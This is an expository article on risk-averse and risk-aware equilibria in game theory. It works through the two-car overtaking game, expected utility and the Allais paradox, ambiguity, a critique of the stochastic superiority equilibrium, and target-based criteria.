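# Risk-averse and risk-aware equilibria in games

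## Games, expected payoff and the sources of risk

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Its best-known solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which each player does as well as possible given what the others do. In the standard theory, doing well means having a high average payoff. In risk-averse and risk-aware equilibria, players still respond as well as possible to each other, but their criterion also accounts for risk, so a player may give up some average payoff to make a disastrous outcome less likely. Economists study such players because people in experiments often don't maximize their average payoff. Computer scientists study them too, because they build software that has to share roads and markets with people.

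### Matrix games and the two-car game

A finite game in matrix form consists of a list of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Players choose their actions simultaneously. A payoff is the number a player receives from an outcome, before any adjustment for the player's attitude to risk.

Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a small example with two cars stuck behind slow tractors. A car that stays in its lane arrives late. A car that overtakes alone arrives early, but if both overtake they cause a long delay. The row car's payoff comes first in each cell:

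| | Stay | Overtake |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 5, 5 | 0, 20 |
| **Overtake** | 20, 0 | −50, −50 |

A pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, such as "overtake with probability 0.2". When players mix independently of one another, the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the individual probabilities, and player $i$'s expected payoff is

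$$U_i(\sigma) = \sum_{a} u_i(a) \prod_{j} \sigma_j(a_j),$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the payoff at the combination $a$ and $\sigma_j(a_j)$ is the probability that player $j$ takes action $a_j$. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other by the player's own criterion, given the others' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium the criterion is $U_i$, and every player's strategy is a best response to the rest.

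The table shows two equilibria of the two-car game, both with one car overtaking and the other staying. If the other car stays, overtaking yields 20 and staying yields 5. If the other car overtakes, staying yields 0 and overtaking yields −50. The two equilibria differ in which car goes first, so they are of little help to drivers who have no way of settling that.

The game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Let $q$ be the probability that the other car overtakes. Staying has expected payoff $5(1-q)$, and overtaking has $20(1-q) - 50q$. A driver mixes only if the two are equal, which gives $65q = 15$, or $q = 3/13$, about 0.23. Each driver's expected payoff is $50/13$, about 3.85. Both cars stay about 59% of the time, exactly one overtakes about 36% of the time, and both overtake and block the road about 5% of the time.

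A security strategy sets aside any guess about the opponent. It is the strategy with the highest guaranteed expected payoff, the one that solves

$$\max_{\sigma_i} \min_{\sigma_{-i}} U_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}),$$

where $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone else. A driver who overtakes with probability $p$ expects $5 + 15p$ if the other car stays and $-50p$ if it overtakes. The second figure is always the lower one, and it is highest at $p = 0$. The security strategy is therefore to stay, which guarantees 0. Two drivers who both follow it get 5 each, more than the mixed equilibrium gives them, though the arrangement is not an equilibrium because either could then gain by overtaking.

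In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Nash equilibria and security strategies coincide. In other games they can differ widely. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, argue that Nash strategies often give too little protection against an opponent who deviates, and security strategies too much. In the two-car game, the overtaking driver's payoff in a pure equilibrium falls from 20 to −50 if the other driver deviates, while the security strategy rules out the payoff of 20.

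### Linearity, and what Nash's proof needs

The formula for $U_i$ is linear in each player's own probabilities, so the payoff of a mixed strategy is the average of its pure strategies' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Osborne (2004) concludes in the textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* that a properly mixed strategy is never the only best response, because either some pure strategy does better or every mixture of the same actions does equally well. This is why the calculation above could start by setting two payoffs equal. It also has the odd result that a driver's equilibrium probability depends on the other driver's payoffs, since that probability must make the other driver indifferent.

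The mathematician John Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. The proof shows where linearity matters. Take any set of strategies. For each pure strategy $\pi_{i\alpha}$ of player $i$, let $\varphi_{i\alpha}$ be the amount the player would gain by switching to it, or zero if the switch would bring no gain. Then shift each player's probabilities towards the strategies with positive gains:

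$$s_i' = \frac{s_i + \sum_\alpha \varphi_{i\alpha}\, \pi_{i\alpha}}{1 + \sum_\alpha \varphi_{i\alpha}}.$$

This map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged. In that set, the payoff of each player's mixture is an average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, so at least one of those pure strategies has a payoff no higher than the mixture's and therefore zero gain. If any of the player's other gains were positive, the map would reduce that strategy's probability. The map leaves the probability unchanged, so all gains are zero and no player can improve by switching.

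The argument depends on a mixture's value being an average of the values of its parts. If a player's criterion is not linear in the player's own probabilities, the mixture's value may not lie between those values, and a mixed strategy can be better even when no pure strategy is.

### Expected utility and the independence axiom

Nash's players need not be indifferent to risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms, one can assign a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. These numbers, called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, already reflect the person's attitude to risk. Osborne points out that a player who maximises expected utility may like or dislike risk arbitrarily strongly.

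Suppose the entries in the two-car table are sums of money, and a driver values them with a utility function that is concave, meaning that each extra unit of money adds less than the one before. Let 0 and 5 keep their values, let 20 be worth 12 and let −50 be worth −100. The pure equilibria stay the same, because the order of the outcomes has not changed. The mixed one moves. The driver is now indifferent when $5(1-q) = 12(1-q) - 100q$, which gives $q = 7/107$, about 0.07 where it was 0.23. Nash's definition needs no amendment here, only a new table. (If just one of the two drivers is risk-averse in this way, it is the *other* driver who overtakes less in the mixed equilibrium, for the reason given above.)

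Slumbers and colleagues use the same game to criticise expected utility, arguing that averaging gives too little weight to large losses that rarely happen. If the other car overtakes one time in a hundred, overtaking still has an expected payoff of 19.3, against 4.95 for staying. But if the −50 is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, it already reflects the driver's attitude to risk. For a driver who would rather stay at those odds, −50 is the wrong value, and the correct one is below −1,485. The criticism is stronger when the payoffs come from a source other than the player's choices among lotteries, such as money, travel time or a reward written by an engineer.

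Some preferences cannot be captured by any choice of numbers in the table, so modelling them requires changing the rule that evaluates the lottery. The axiom at issue is independence, which Crawford's *Equilibrium without Independence* (1990) states as follows. For any lotteries A, B and C and any positive probability $p$, a person weakly prefers A to B if and only if that person weakly prefers "A with probability $p$, otherwise C" to "B with probability $p$, otherwise C". Whatever the two options share should not affect the choice between them. Together with completeness, transitivity and continuity, the axiom makes the value of a lottery linear in its probabilities.

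Many people violate it. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, which Osborne reproduces, one choice is between \$2 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of \$10 million, an 89% chance of \$2 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Another choice is between an 11% chance of \$2 million and a 10% chance of \$10 million, with nothing otherwise in both cases. A significant fraction of people take the certain \$2 million in the one and the 10% chance of \$10 million in the other. But the two choices differ only in the shared part. Both offer, with probability 0.11, either \$2 million or a gamble that pays \$10 million ten times in eleven; the remaining 0.89 brings \$2 million in one problem and nothing in the other. If a utility function $u$ explained the certain choice, then

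$$u(2) > 0.1\,u(10) + 0.89\,u(2) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and replacing $0.89\,u(2)$ by $0.89\,u(0)$ on both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(2) + 0.89\,u(0) > 0.1\,u(10) + 0.9\,u(0),$$

which is the opposite of what the same people choose in the other problem.

The evidence is limited because nobody has paid subjects millions of dollars, and experiments with ordinary stakes find few violations. Random mistakes do not explain the pattern, however. Osborne notes that people show it significantly more often than its mirror image, whereas symmetric errors would produce the two equally often.

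Some models replace expected payoff with the probability of a good result, or with a risk measure, a rule that turns a random payoff into one number and can weigh bad outcomes more heavily than the mean does. A simple example is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. For a driver who overtakes, the variance is $4900\,q(1-q)$, which is a curve in $q$, whereas averaging the entries of any table gives a straight line in $q$. Crawford therefore describes a game by the money each player gets from each combination of actions and, separately, each player's preferences over the resulting lotteries. He also warns that players whose preferences violate independence may be unwilling to randomise as a mixed equilibrium requires, and that a Nash equilibrium may then not exist.

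### Three sources of chance

A player who maximises expected payoff can ignore where the randomness comes from, because only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter. Under a nonlinear criterion, it matters which source of randomness the player is averse to. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, distinguish randomness in the environment, randomness from opponents' mixing, and a player's own randomising.

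The environment is everything that no player controls. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) studies games in which players move along the edges of a graph, and represents the environment by points where the next edge is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi (2020), in *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games*, instead treat every payoff as a random variable with a known distribution. In the two-car game, overtaking a car that stays might give a payoff of 30 on a dry road and 10 on a wet one, each with probability one half. A Nash player needs only the average, 20, but a player who cares about the spread must also take the two possible payoffs into account.

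Opponents' mixing can create risk even when the payoff table is certain. At the mixed equilibrium, staying and overtaking both have an expected payoff of 3.85, but staying gives 5 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 2, while overtaking gives 20 or −50, with a standard deviation of about 29. The equilibrium requires drivers to be indifferent between the two, and almost any dislike of spread would make them prefer staying.

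It is hard to say whether a player's own randomising counts as risk. Suppose the other car is certain to stay and a driver tosses a fair coin to decide whether to overtake. The payoff is 5 or 20, with a mean of 12.5 and a variance of 56.25. A risk-averse driver should dislike tossing the coin if it counts as risk, but otherwise the driver faces no risk. Mazumdar and colleagues do not count a player's own randomising as risk. They note that work on risk-sensitive decision-making commonly leaves it out, on the view that players are averse to chance outside their control. They also note that an equilibrium may not exist if it is counted.

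How natural it seems to exclude a player's own randomising from the risk they face depends on how one interprets a mixed strategy. Osborne gives two interpretations that lead to the same probabilities. In the first, each driver randomises. In the second, drivers come from a large population in which 3 out of 13 always overtake and the rest never do. Drivers in this population don't randomise, so the only risk each one faces comes from whom they happen to meet.

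### Risk and ambiguity

So far, every chance event has had known probabilities. Decision theorists call this risk, and they use the term ambiguity when the player does not know the probabilities. A common way to model ambiguity is to specify the set of probability distributions that the player considers possible, called an ambiguity set, and to judge each strategy cautiously, by its lowest expected payoff over that set.

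Ambiguity about probabilities can change a player's choice even if the player otherwise cares only about expected payoff. Suppose a driver believes only that the other car will overtake with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. At the midpoint, 0.2, overtaking has the higher expected payoff, 6 against 4 for staying. At 0.3, the worst case for both actions, overtaking gives −1 and staying gives 3.5, so a driver who compares worst cases stays.

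Here the ambiguity is about the opponent, as it is for Lanzetti and colleagues, who place the ambiguity set around the opponents' equilibrium strategies. The result is a Nash equilibrium if the set contains only those strategies, and players use their security strategies if it contains every possible strategy. *Data-Driven Games with Coherent Risk Measures* (Gangwani and Sinha, 2026) studies ambiguity about the environment, where players have data on past payoffs but do not know the distribution behind them.

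Ambiguity, like an aversion to spread, can make the value of a mixed strategy nonlinear in its probabilities. In an example from Gangwani and Sinha, the environment has two possible states. Against a given action of the opponent, one of the player's actions pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the other action pays the reverse. The player knows only that the probability of the first state lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so each action has a worst-case expected payoff of 0.3. Mixing them half and half gives an expected payoff of 0.5 whatever the true probability is. Randomizing therefore protects the player against not knowing the odds, although a risk-averse player might prefer not to randomize. A table with 0.3 in both cells would undervalue the mixture, and Gangwani and Sinha prove that, in general, one cannot reduce such a game to a table of worst-case payoffs.

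## Maximising the probability of the best payoff

A player who faces uncertain payoffs can choose the action most likely to give the highest payoff, rather than the one with the highest average payoff. Yekkehkhany and colleagues used this criterion in a 2020 preprint to define what they called a risk-averse equilibrium. Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi (2021) renamed it the stochastic superiority equilibrium in the version published in *Decision Analysis*, *Stochastic Superiority Equilibrium in Game Theory*.

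Their motivating example is the smartphone market. Samsung spent an estimated \$3 billion on recalling a phone whose batteries caught fire, Amazon lost at least \$170 million on its Fire Phone, and Microsoft paid \$7.2 billion for Nokia and gave up making phones a few years later. All three could absorb the loss and try again. A company worth \$500 million would have to stake most of its resources on one attempt, and would have no later attempts to make up for bad luck.

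### From payoffs to a table of probabilities

In the model, each player's payoff $U_i(s)$ from a combination of actions $s$ is a random variable with a known distribution, independent of the payoffs from other combinations. The other players use mixed strategies $\sigma_{-i}$. Player $i$'s best responses are the actions $s_i$ that maximise

$$P\big(\bar U_i(s_i, \sigma_{-i}) \ge \bar U_i(s_i', \sigma_{-i}) \text{ for every other action } s_i'\big),$$

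together with all mixtures of those actions. Here $\bar U_i(s_i, \sigma_{-i})$ is the payoff that $s_i$ brings when the others draw their actions from $\sigma_{-i}$. In a stochastic superiority equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response in this sense. Where payoffs can tie, a random draw with equal chances decides which action counts as the best.

The comparison takes place within a single play. The others draw their actions once, and all of player $i$'s actions face that same draw. One can therefore treat each combination $s_{-i}$ of the others' actions separately and compute

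$$p_i(s_i, s_{-i}) = P\big(U_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge U_i(s_i', s_{-i}) \text{ for every other action } s_i'\big),$$

the probability that $s_i$ is the best reply to $s_{-i}$ once chance has settled the payoffs. The quantity that the player maximises is then

$$\sum_{s_{-i}} p_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \sigma_j(s_j).$$

This is the ordinary expected-payoff formula with $p_i$ in place of the payoff, so the stochastic superiority equilibria of a game are the Nash equilibria of a second game whose payoffs are the probabilities $p_i$. Any method for finding Nash equilibria will find them when applied to this second game, and one can delete its strictly dominated actions.

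In the two-car game the payoffs are certain, so every probability is 0 or 1:

| | Stay | Overtake |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Overtake** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The two outcomes in which one car overtakes and the other stays are still equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver overtakes with probability $q$. Overtaking is then the better action with probability $1-q$ and staying with probability $q$. These must be equal, so $q = 1/2$.

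Drivers who follow this rule overtake more than twice as often as Nash players, for whom $q = 3/13$. Both cars overtake a quarter of the time, against about 5% in the Nash equilibrium, and the average payoff falls from 3.85 to −6.25. If the collision payoff were −1 or −1,000,000 instead of −50, $q$ would still be 1/2, because the collision payoff affects the table of probabilities only by being lower than the payoff from staying when the other car overtakes. A concave utility function lowered the Nash probability from 0.23 to 0.07 by giving the loss more weight, but it doesn't change $q$ here because it preserves the order of the payoffs.

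Existence follows at once from Nash's theorem, since the table of probabilities is itself a finite game. Yekkehkhany and colleagues prove it directly, with Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that assign a whole set to each point. Their map assigns to each set of strategies all the best responses to it, and an equilibrium is a set of strategies that belongs to its own image. Kakutani's theorem guarantees one under four conditions:

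- The space of strategies is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. Lists of probabilities always form such a space.
- Every player always has a best response. A maximum over finitely many actions exists.
- A mixture of two best responses is a best response. Such a mixture uses only actions that already have the highest probability of being best.
- The map has a closed graph, so that best responses along a converging sequence of strategies converge to a best response at the limit. This holds because the probabilities vary continuously with the others' strategies.

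The condition on mixtures fails for many other risk-sensitive criteria. It holds here because a mixture's value is the average of the values of its actions, so a player's own randomising never counts as a risk.

### Three games with random payoffs

Two of the examples in the preprint use payoffs that cluster tightly around one or two values, never more than half a unit away. In the game that leads to a mixed equilibrium, the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player Left or Right. Both players have the same payoff distributions, though they draw from them separately:

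| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | about 2 (60%) or 7 (40%) | about 3 |
| **Down** | about 3 | about 1 |

The means are 4, 3, 3 and 1. Up has the higher mean whatever the column player does, and Left has the higher mean whatever the row player does, so the only Nash equilibrium is Up with Left, which gives each player 4 on average. The probabilities tell a different story. Against Left, Up is better than Down only when it pays 7, which happens 40% of the time. Against Right, Up is always better. The table of probabilities is

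| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0.4, 0.4 | 1, 0.6 |
| **Down** | 0.6, 1 | 0, 0 |

and it has two pure equilibria, Up with Right and Down with Left. For the mixed one, let the row player choose Up with probability $\sigma$. Left is then the column player's better action with probability

$$0.4\,\sigma + 1\cdot(1-\sigma) = 1 - 0.6\,\sigma,$$

and the column player is indifferent when this equals one half, at $\sigma = 5/6$. By symmetry the column player chooses Left with probability 5/6. The average payoff in this equilibrium is $131/36$, about 3.64, where the Nash players had 4.

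In the other small example the gap is wider. Up with Left again gives 2 or 7, with a mean of 4, and Up with Right gives about 3. Down with Left gives 1 (60%) or 6 (40%), with a mean of 3, and Down with Right gives 2 (70%) or 12 (30%), with a mean of 5. The game has two pure Nash equilibria, Up with Left and Down with Right, and a mixed one in which the row player chooses Up and the column player chooses Left, each with probability 2/3. But Up gives the row player more than Down 76% of the time against Left and 70% of the time against Right, and Right gives the column player more than Left 60% of the time against Up and 72% against Down. The only stochastic superiority equilibrium is therefore Up with Right, where both players have a mean payoff of 3, compared with 4 or 5 at the pure Nash equilibria. However, a payoff of about 3 is nearly certain there, and Yekkehkhany and colleagues call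 this outcome less risky than either pure Nash equilibrium.

Yekkehkhany and colleagues support the rule with a simulation of a similar game in which the size of the lucky payoffs depends on a number $a$. Up with Left pays 1 (60%) or $a$ (40%), Down with Right pays 2 (70%) or $a+2$ (30%), and the other two combinations pay about 3. For $a$ above 3.33, Down with Right is a Nash equilibrium. Up with Right and Down with Left are stochastic superiority equilibria for every $a$. For each value of $a$, they ran a million rounds and drew one player's payoff under both kinds of equilibrium in each round. The stochastic superiority payoff was higher in more than half the rounds. The abstract of *Stochastic Superiority Equilibrium in Game Theory* gives the share as 70% "in certain cases".

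In the preprint's game, that figure can be found without a simulation, because a payoff of 3 beats a gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.7. The simulation counts how often one payoff exceeds the other but not by how much, so it scores the equilibria by nearly the same standard the players already use. With $a = 10$, the player in the stochastic superiority equilibrium is ahead by 1 in 70% of the rounds and behind by 9 in the other 30%, and so collects about two million less than the Nash player over the million rounds.

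### Committing to one action for several rounds

Yekkehkhany and colleagues extend the model to players who meet $M$ times. Each player draws an action in the first round, possibly from a mixed strategy, and must repeat it in every later round. A player's total payoff is the sum of $M$ independent draws from the same distribution, and the player maximises the probability that this total is the highest available. The existence proof applies unchanged.

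Adding a second round changes the equilibria in both of the small examples above. In the game with the 5/6 equilibrium, two rounds of Up against Left give a higher total than two rounds of Down if at least one of them yields 7, which has probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. Up is now the better action against both Left and Right, and the equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. In the game where players settled for a mean of 3, Down becomes the better reply to Right because it gives the higher total with probability $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, and the two pure Nash equilibria are equilibria again. The one-shot predictions in these games therefore apply only to players who are sure that they will play only once.

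However, repetition does not always lead to the Nash equilibrium. As $M$ grows, the law of large numbers makes the action with the higher mean almost certain to give the higher payoff against any fixed action of the opponent, so each probability tends to 0 or 1. The size of the difference between the means still has no effect. In the game with means 4, 3, 3 and 5, the mixed equilibrium tends to one half for each action, not to the Nash value of 2/3. In the two-car game, the payoffs are certain, so repetition multiplies them all by $M$ without changing their order. Drivers who commit to one action for a thousand rounds therefore still overtake with probability 1/2.

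### Size, menu and correlation

The rule predates the equilibrium. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, a short 1963 paper, Samuelson states it as an axiom that people should choose whichever of two options is more likely to leave them better off. He grants the axiom "superficial attractiveness" but rejects it, partly because of a bet that wins a million dollars with probability 0.51 and loses a million with probability 0.49. Few people could accept this bet, and few of those who could would want to, but the axiom requires everyone to prefer it to not betting.

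Suppose that one action pays 1 for certain and another pays 1.01 with probability 0.6 and −1,000 with probability 0.4. A player who maximises the probability of the best payoff takes the gamble, even though its mean is about −399 and it can pay only 0.01 more than the certain action. The player would make the same choice however large the possible loss.

Samuelson's other objection is that the axiom can lead to preferences that run in a circle, and a set of three lotteries shows how. Each pays one of three amounts with equal probability, independently of the others:

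- A pays 2, 4 or 9.
- B pays 1, 6 or 8.
- C pays 3, 5 or 7.

In pairwise comparisons, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. This cycle does not arise when all three are available, because the rule selects the lottery most likely to beat both others. A does so in 10 of the 27 equally likely cases, B in 10 and C in 7, so a player may choose A but not C. If B then becomes unavailable, C is the better choice, even though the player was not using B and A and C have not changed.

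Montes, Montes and De Baets (2018), in *Multivariate winning probabilities*, study the same quantity as a general tool for comparing random variables. They prove that it always ranks a fixed set of options consistently, but that the ranking can reverse in a smaller set. Removing an option that is never the best in any state leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged. Because the ranking can reverse, the equilibrium of a game can depend on actions that nobody takes. A Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium when an action its owner never uses is deleted, whereas in a stochastic superiority equilibrium the deletion can give that player a reason to switch.

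The rule also depends on how the payoffs of different actions are related. Suppose one die roll determines the payoffs of two actions. The first pays the number rolled. The second pays half a point more than the number rolled, except on a six, when it pays 0.5. The second action's possible payoffs are therefore 0.5, 1.5 and so on up to 5.5, all equally likely and each half a point below a payoff of the first. Any player who prefers more to less and considers only the odds of each payoff will choose the first action. The rule selects the second because it pays more on every roll from one to five.

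With a separate die for each action, the first would win 21 times in 36. This agrees with a theorem of Montes and colleagues. If the options are independent and ties have probability zero, an option that is at least as likely as each of the others to exceed any given amount also has the highest probability of being best. Yekkehkhany and colleagues assume independence, which rules out examples like the die. The assumption is hard to defend in their smartphone market, where the same consumer demand would affect the return on every product a company might launch.

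It is odd that the correlation matters, because a player only receives the payoff of the action taken. The other action's payoff matters only for comparison, as in regret theory, where people compare what they get with what they passed up. *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner* (Blavatskyy, 2006) makes this connection formal for choices between two lotteries. The rule has the mathematical structure of regret theory, except that outcomes are only ranked and a liking for winning replaces the aversion to regret.

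A similar question is whether all of a player's actions should be compared against the same draw of the opponents' actions. Yekkehkhany and colleagues use the same draw, but they also work out the alternative, in which the opponent draws afresh for each of the player's actions. The equation for the game with the 5/6 equilibrium then becomes quadratic, and its solution moves from 0.833 to 0.854. They prefer the common draw because the opponent takes only one action in a single play, and their simulations confirm that only this version makes both of a player's actions equally likely to give the higher payoff. The choice makes no difference in the two-car game. Overtaking has a payoff of 20 or −50 and staying has a payoff of 5 or 0, so overtaking does better exactly when the draw it is compared against is "stay", and $q$ is 1/2 either way.

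### The argument from one-shot play

The case for replacing expected payoff rests on the small company that gets only one attempt. Put as premises and conclusions, it runs as follows:

1. The reason to maximise expected payoff is that over many plays the average payoff comes close to it.
2. A player who plays once, or a handful of times, cannot rely on that.
3. Such a player therefore has no reason to maximise expected payoff.
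4. In a single play the sensible aim is to get the highest payoff on offer, so the player should choose the action most likely to bring it.

A gamble's average payout can take many plays to approach its expected value. *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run* (Wedell and Bockenholt, 1990) describes a 1981 simulation in which Lola Lopes had businesses sell a gamble with an infinite expected payout for \$100 a time. After a million sales each, 90 in 100 businesses were still in profit, although a seller guided by the expected payout would never have offered the gamble.

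The argument's weak point is its assumption that long-run averages are the only reason to maximise an expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two kinds of defence for expected utility, one based on the long run and the other on representation theorems, such as the one that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from their axioms. Those axioms concern single choices between lotteries, so a player who accepts them has the same reason to maximise expected utility in one play as in a thousand. Maximising expected utility will also keep a small company out of the market if bankruptcy has a very low utility for it.

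Samuelson goes further, denying that repetition alone turns a bad bet into a good one. He had offered colleagues at lunch a coin bet that would win them \$200 or lose them \$100. One refused, saying that he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser must refuse the series if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might bring him to. Whatever the first 99 bets had done, he would refuse the last one. Knowing this, he would refuse the one before it, and so on back to the first. The near-certainty of an overall gain does not change this, because there is still a small chance of a loss, which could be as large as \$10,000. Samuelson observes that an insurer becomes safer when more owners share the risk of the same ships, not when the same owners insure more ships.

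The theorem has a limited scope. Samuelson warns that a long series may be acceptable if the single bet becomes attractive at higher wealth, and *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) shows that accepting long series of good bets can be consistent with expected utility.

The best reply on behalf of the one-shot player is to challenge a premise of the proof. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, identifies this premise as event-wise dominance. It requires that if you would prefer one option to another given each of several events that together cover all the possibilities, you should prefer it overall. This implies that the colleague should prefer the package of 99 bets to the package of 100, since he would refuse the hundredth bet after any result of the first 99. Amos Tversky and Maya Bar-Hillel defended Samuelson's conclusion in *Risk* (1983) and thought the assumptions behind it unobjectionable.

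Stefánsson replies that they conflated two principles. Hardly anyone disputes the weaker one, which applies only when the preference holds in every fully specified state of the world, including how the last coin lands. The colleague does not meet this condition, because he would rather have the bet in every state where the hundredth coin lands his way. He violates only the stronger principle, which is so close to the independence axiom that people who find the Allais choices reasonable already have grounds to reject it. On this view, he can consistently turn down one bet and accept a hundred.

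The reply justifies treating one play differently from many. But a person who rejects event-wise dominance must still explain why a single play should be evaluated on its own. Stefánsson, crediting Johanna Thoma, notes that someone who follows a theory of this kind may have to reject a bet on its own but accept the same bet as one of many in a lifetime. A company with \$500 million also makes other risky decisions, and its choice may depend on whether it considers them together.

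People do choose differently when a gamble is repeated. Wedell and Bockenholt asked 55 students to imagine choosing between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one, for example a 97% chance of one amount and a 31% chance of four times as much. In the tabulated choices, students picked the likely prize in 236 of 392 cases when they would play once and in 170 of 393 when they would play ten times. The $M$-round rule predicts a shift in this direction. For the example pair, the likely prize comes out ahead about two times in three in a single play, and the unlikely one comes out ahead about 64% of the time over ten plays. However, the prizes were hypothetical, and Wedell and Bockenholt explain the result differently. They suppose that people first discard gambles that are unlikely to reach some level they aspire to.

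The remaining step, from "no reason to maximise expected payoff" to "maximise the probability of the best payoff", has no argument behind it. A player who gives up averages could still adopt many other criteria. *When time is of the essence* (Lopes, 1996) defends rules based on probability where people have an aspiration level. Those people are trying to reach a target, whereas the player here is trying to outdo his or her own other options. Samuelson tried the rule on his lunch companion and found that it did not fit. Someone who follows the rule is indifferent to one toss and accepts two, since two tosses leave the bettor ahead three times in four, but the companion said that he would refuse two.

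The rule does not fit the small company either. Failure would bankrupt the company, and an owner who cared about that would want a high probability of survival or a limit on the worst loss. But if entering the market brings a modest profit with probability 0.51 and bankruptcy with probability 0.49, an owner who maximises the probability of the best payoff enters.

### Risk aversion and prospect theory

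In ordinary usage, according to Stefánsson, a person is risk-averse about money if they turn down a bet with a positive expected gain. Players in stochastic superiority equilibria sometimes do this. In the games above, they gave up a 40% chance of 7, or a 30% chance of 12, for a payoff of about 3. But they also accept bets that any risk-averse person would refuse, such as the one with a 40% chance of losing 1,000.

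The lotteries A, B and C give a cleaner test because all three have a mean of 5. C is the least spread out, because its lowest payoff is higher than that of A or B, and so is the sum of its two lowest. Every expected-utility maximiser with a strictly concave utility function therefore prefers C to A and B, but the rule excludes only C. Blavatskyy finds the same mixture of risk attitudes in general. People who follow the rule become more risk-seeking as the best outcome becomes nearly certain and more risk-averse as the worst one does. Given three possible outcomes, they are indifferent between getting the middle one for certain and an even chance of the best and the worst, however bad the worst is.

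"Stochastic superiority" is thus the better name. The motivation also became more cautious when the name changed. The preprint suggests that maximising expected payoff may not be rational in a game played only once, while the abstract of the 2021 article says that players "may choose to deviate" from it because it does not address the uncertainty in payoffs. Yekkehkhany and colleagues also suggest that a player might keep to the single-round strategy even in an endlessly repeated game, to get steadier rewards. But steadiness depends on the spread of payoffs, which the criterion does not take into account.

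The preprint presents the rule as best understood through prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. In one place it describes the theory as the finding that people prefer less volatile options even when the average payoff is lower. In another it gives the more accurate version, that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Neither description leads to the rule. Prospect theory uses a reference point, a value for each gain or loss and a distortion of the probabilities, none of which appears in the definition of $p_i$. A person who feels losses more keenly than gains, as Samuelson's colleague did, would be especially likely to refuse a 40% chance of losing 1,000.

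Blavatskyy's analysis rules out a closer connection to prospect theory. The preference for the most probable winner satisfies betweenness, which means that someone indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any random mixture of the two. Cumulative prospect theory, the version Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, violates this condition except where it reduces to expected utility. The preference and prospect theory therefore share only a motivation, since both start from the fact that people do not always maximise the average.

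Blavatskyy sees the rule as a plausible shortcut when options have equal or similar expected values, and reports experiments in which people seem to follow it then. In the two-car game, the expected payoffs are far apart, at 2.5 for staying and −15 for overtaking when $q = 1/2$.

Yekkehkhany and colleagues hope to apply their equilibrium to elections, arguing that candidates want to maximise their chance of winning, not their expected number of votes. That is a realistic aim for candidates, but it does not require a new kind of equilibrium. If each candidate receives a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the expected payoff is the probability of winning, so a Nash equilibrium already describes candidates who maximise it. Applied to votes, the stochastic superiority rule would have each candidate choose the platform most likely to draw more votes than their other platforms would have,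 and a candidate who does so can still lose to the opponent.

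## Reaching a target payoff with a given probability

A candidate who needs a majority and a company that has to avoid bankruptcy both have a threshold to reach, and differences in payoff on either side of it matter much less to them. One can model such a player in two ways. The player may fix a target payoff $t$ and choose the strategy with the highest probability of paying at least $t$. Or the player may fix a probability $\beta$, the confidence level, and choose the strategy with the highest value of

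$$Q_\beta(X) = \sup\{u : P(X \ge u) \ge \beta\},$$

where $X$ is the player's random payoff. This number is a quantile of $X$. At $\beta = 0.95$, it is the payoff that the player gets or exceeds at least 95% of the time. Banks use the same number, usually with the sign reversed so that it measures a loss, and call it value-at-risk.

### A target as a step-shaped utility

A player who maximises the probability of getting at least a fixed target $t$ is maximising the expected value of a utility function that equals 1 for payoffs of $t$ or more and 0 for anything less. Nash's theory therefore applies unchanged. The equilibria are the Nash equilibria of a new table in which each payoff is replaced with 1 or 0 or, if the payoff is random, with the probability that it reaches $t$.

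When players maximize the probability of reaching a target, each entry in the table of probabilities depends only on the outcome, and not on which other actions the player has, as it did with the probability of the best payoff. Preferences therefore cannot be cyclic, deleting an unused action gives no player a reason to switch, and correlation between the payoffs of different actions has no effect.

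A player may also care about several payoff levels at once. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, consider a zero-sum game with random payoffs in which a player gives each level a weight and maximises the weighted average of the probabilities of reaching them. They note that a linear program finds the best strategy. Each level adds a step to the utility function, so a single target gives one step, and many small steps can approximate any smooth increasing curve.

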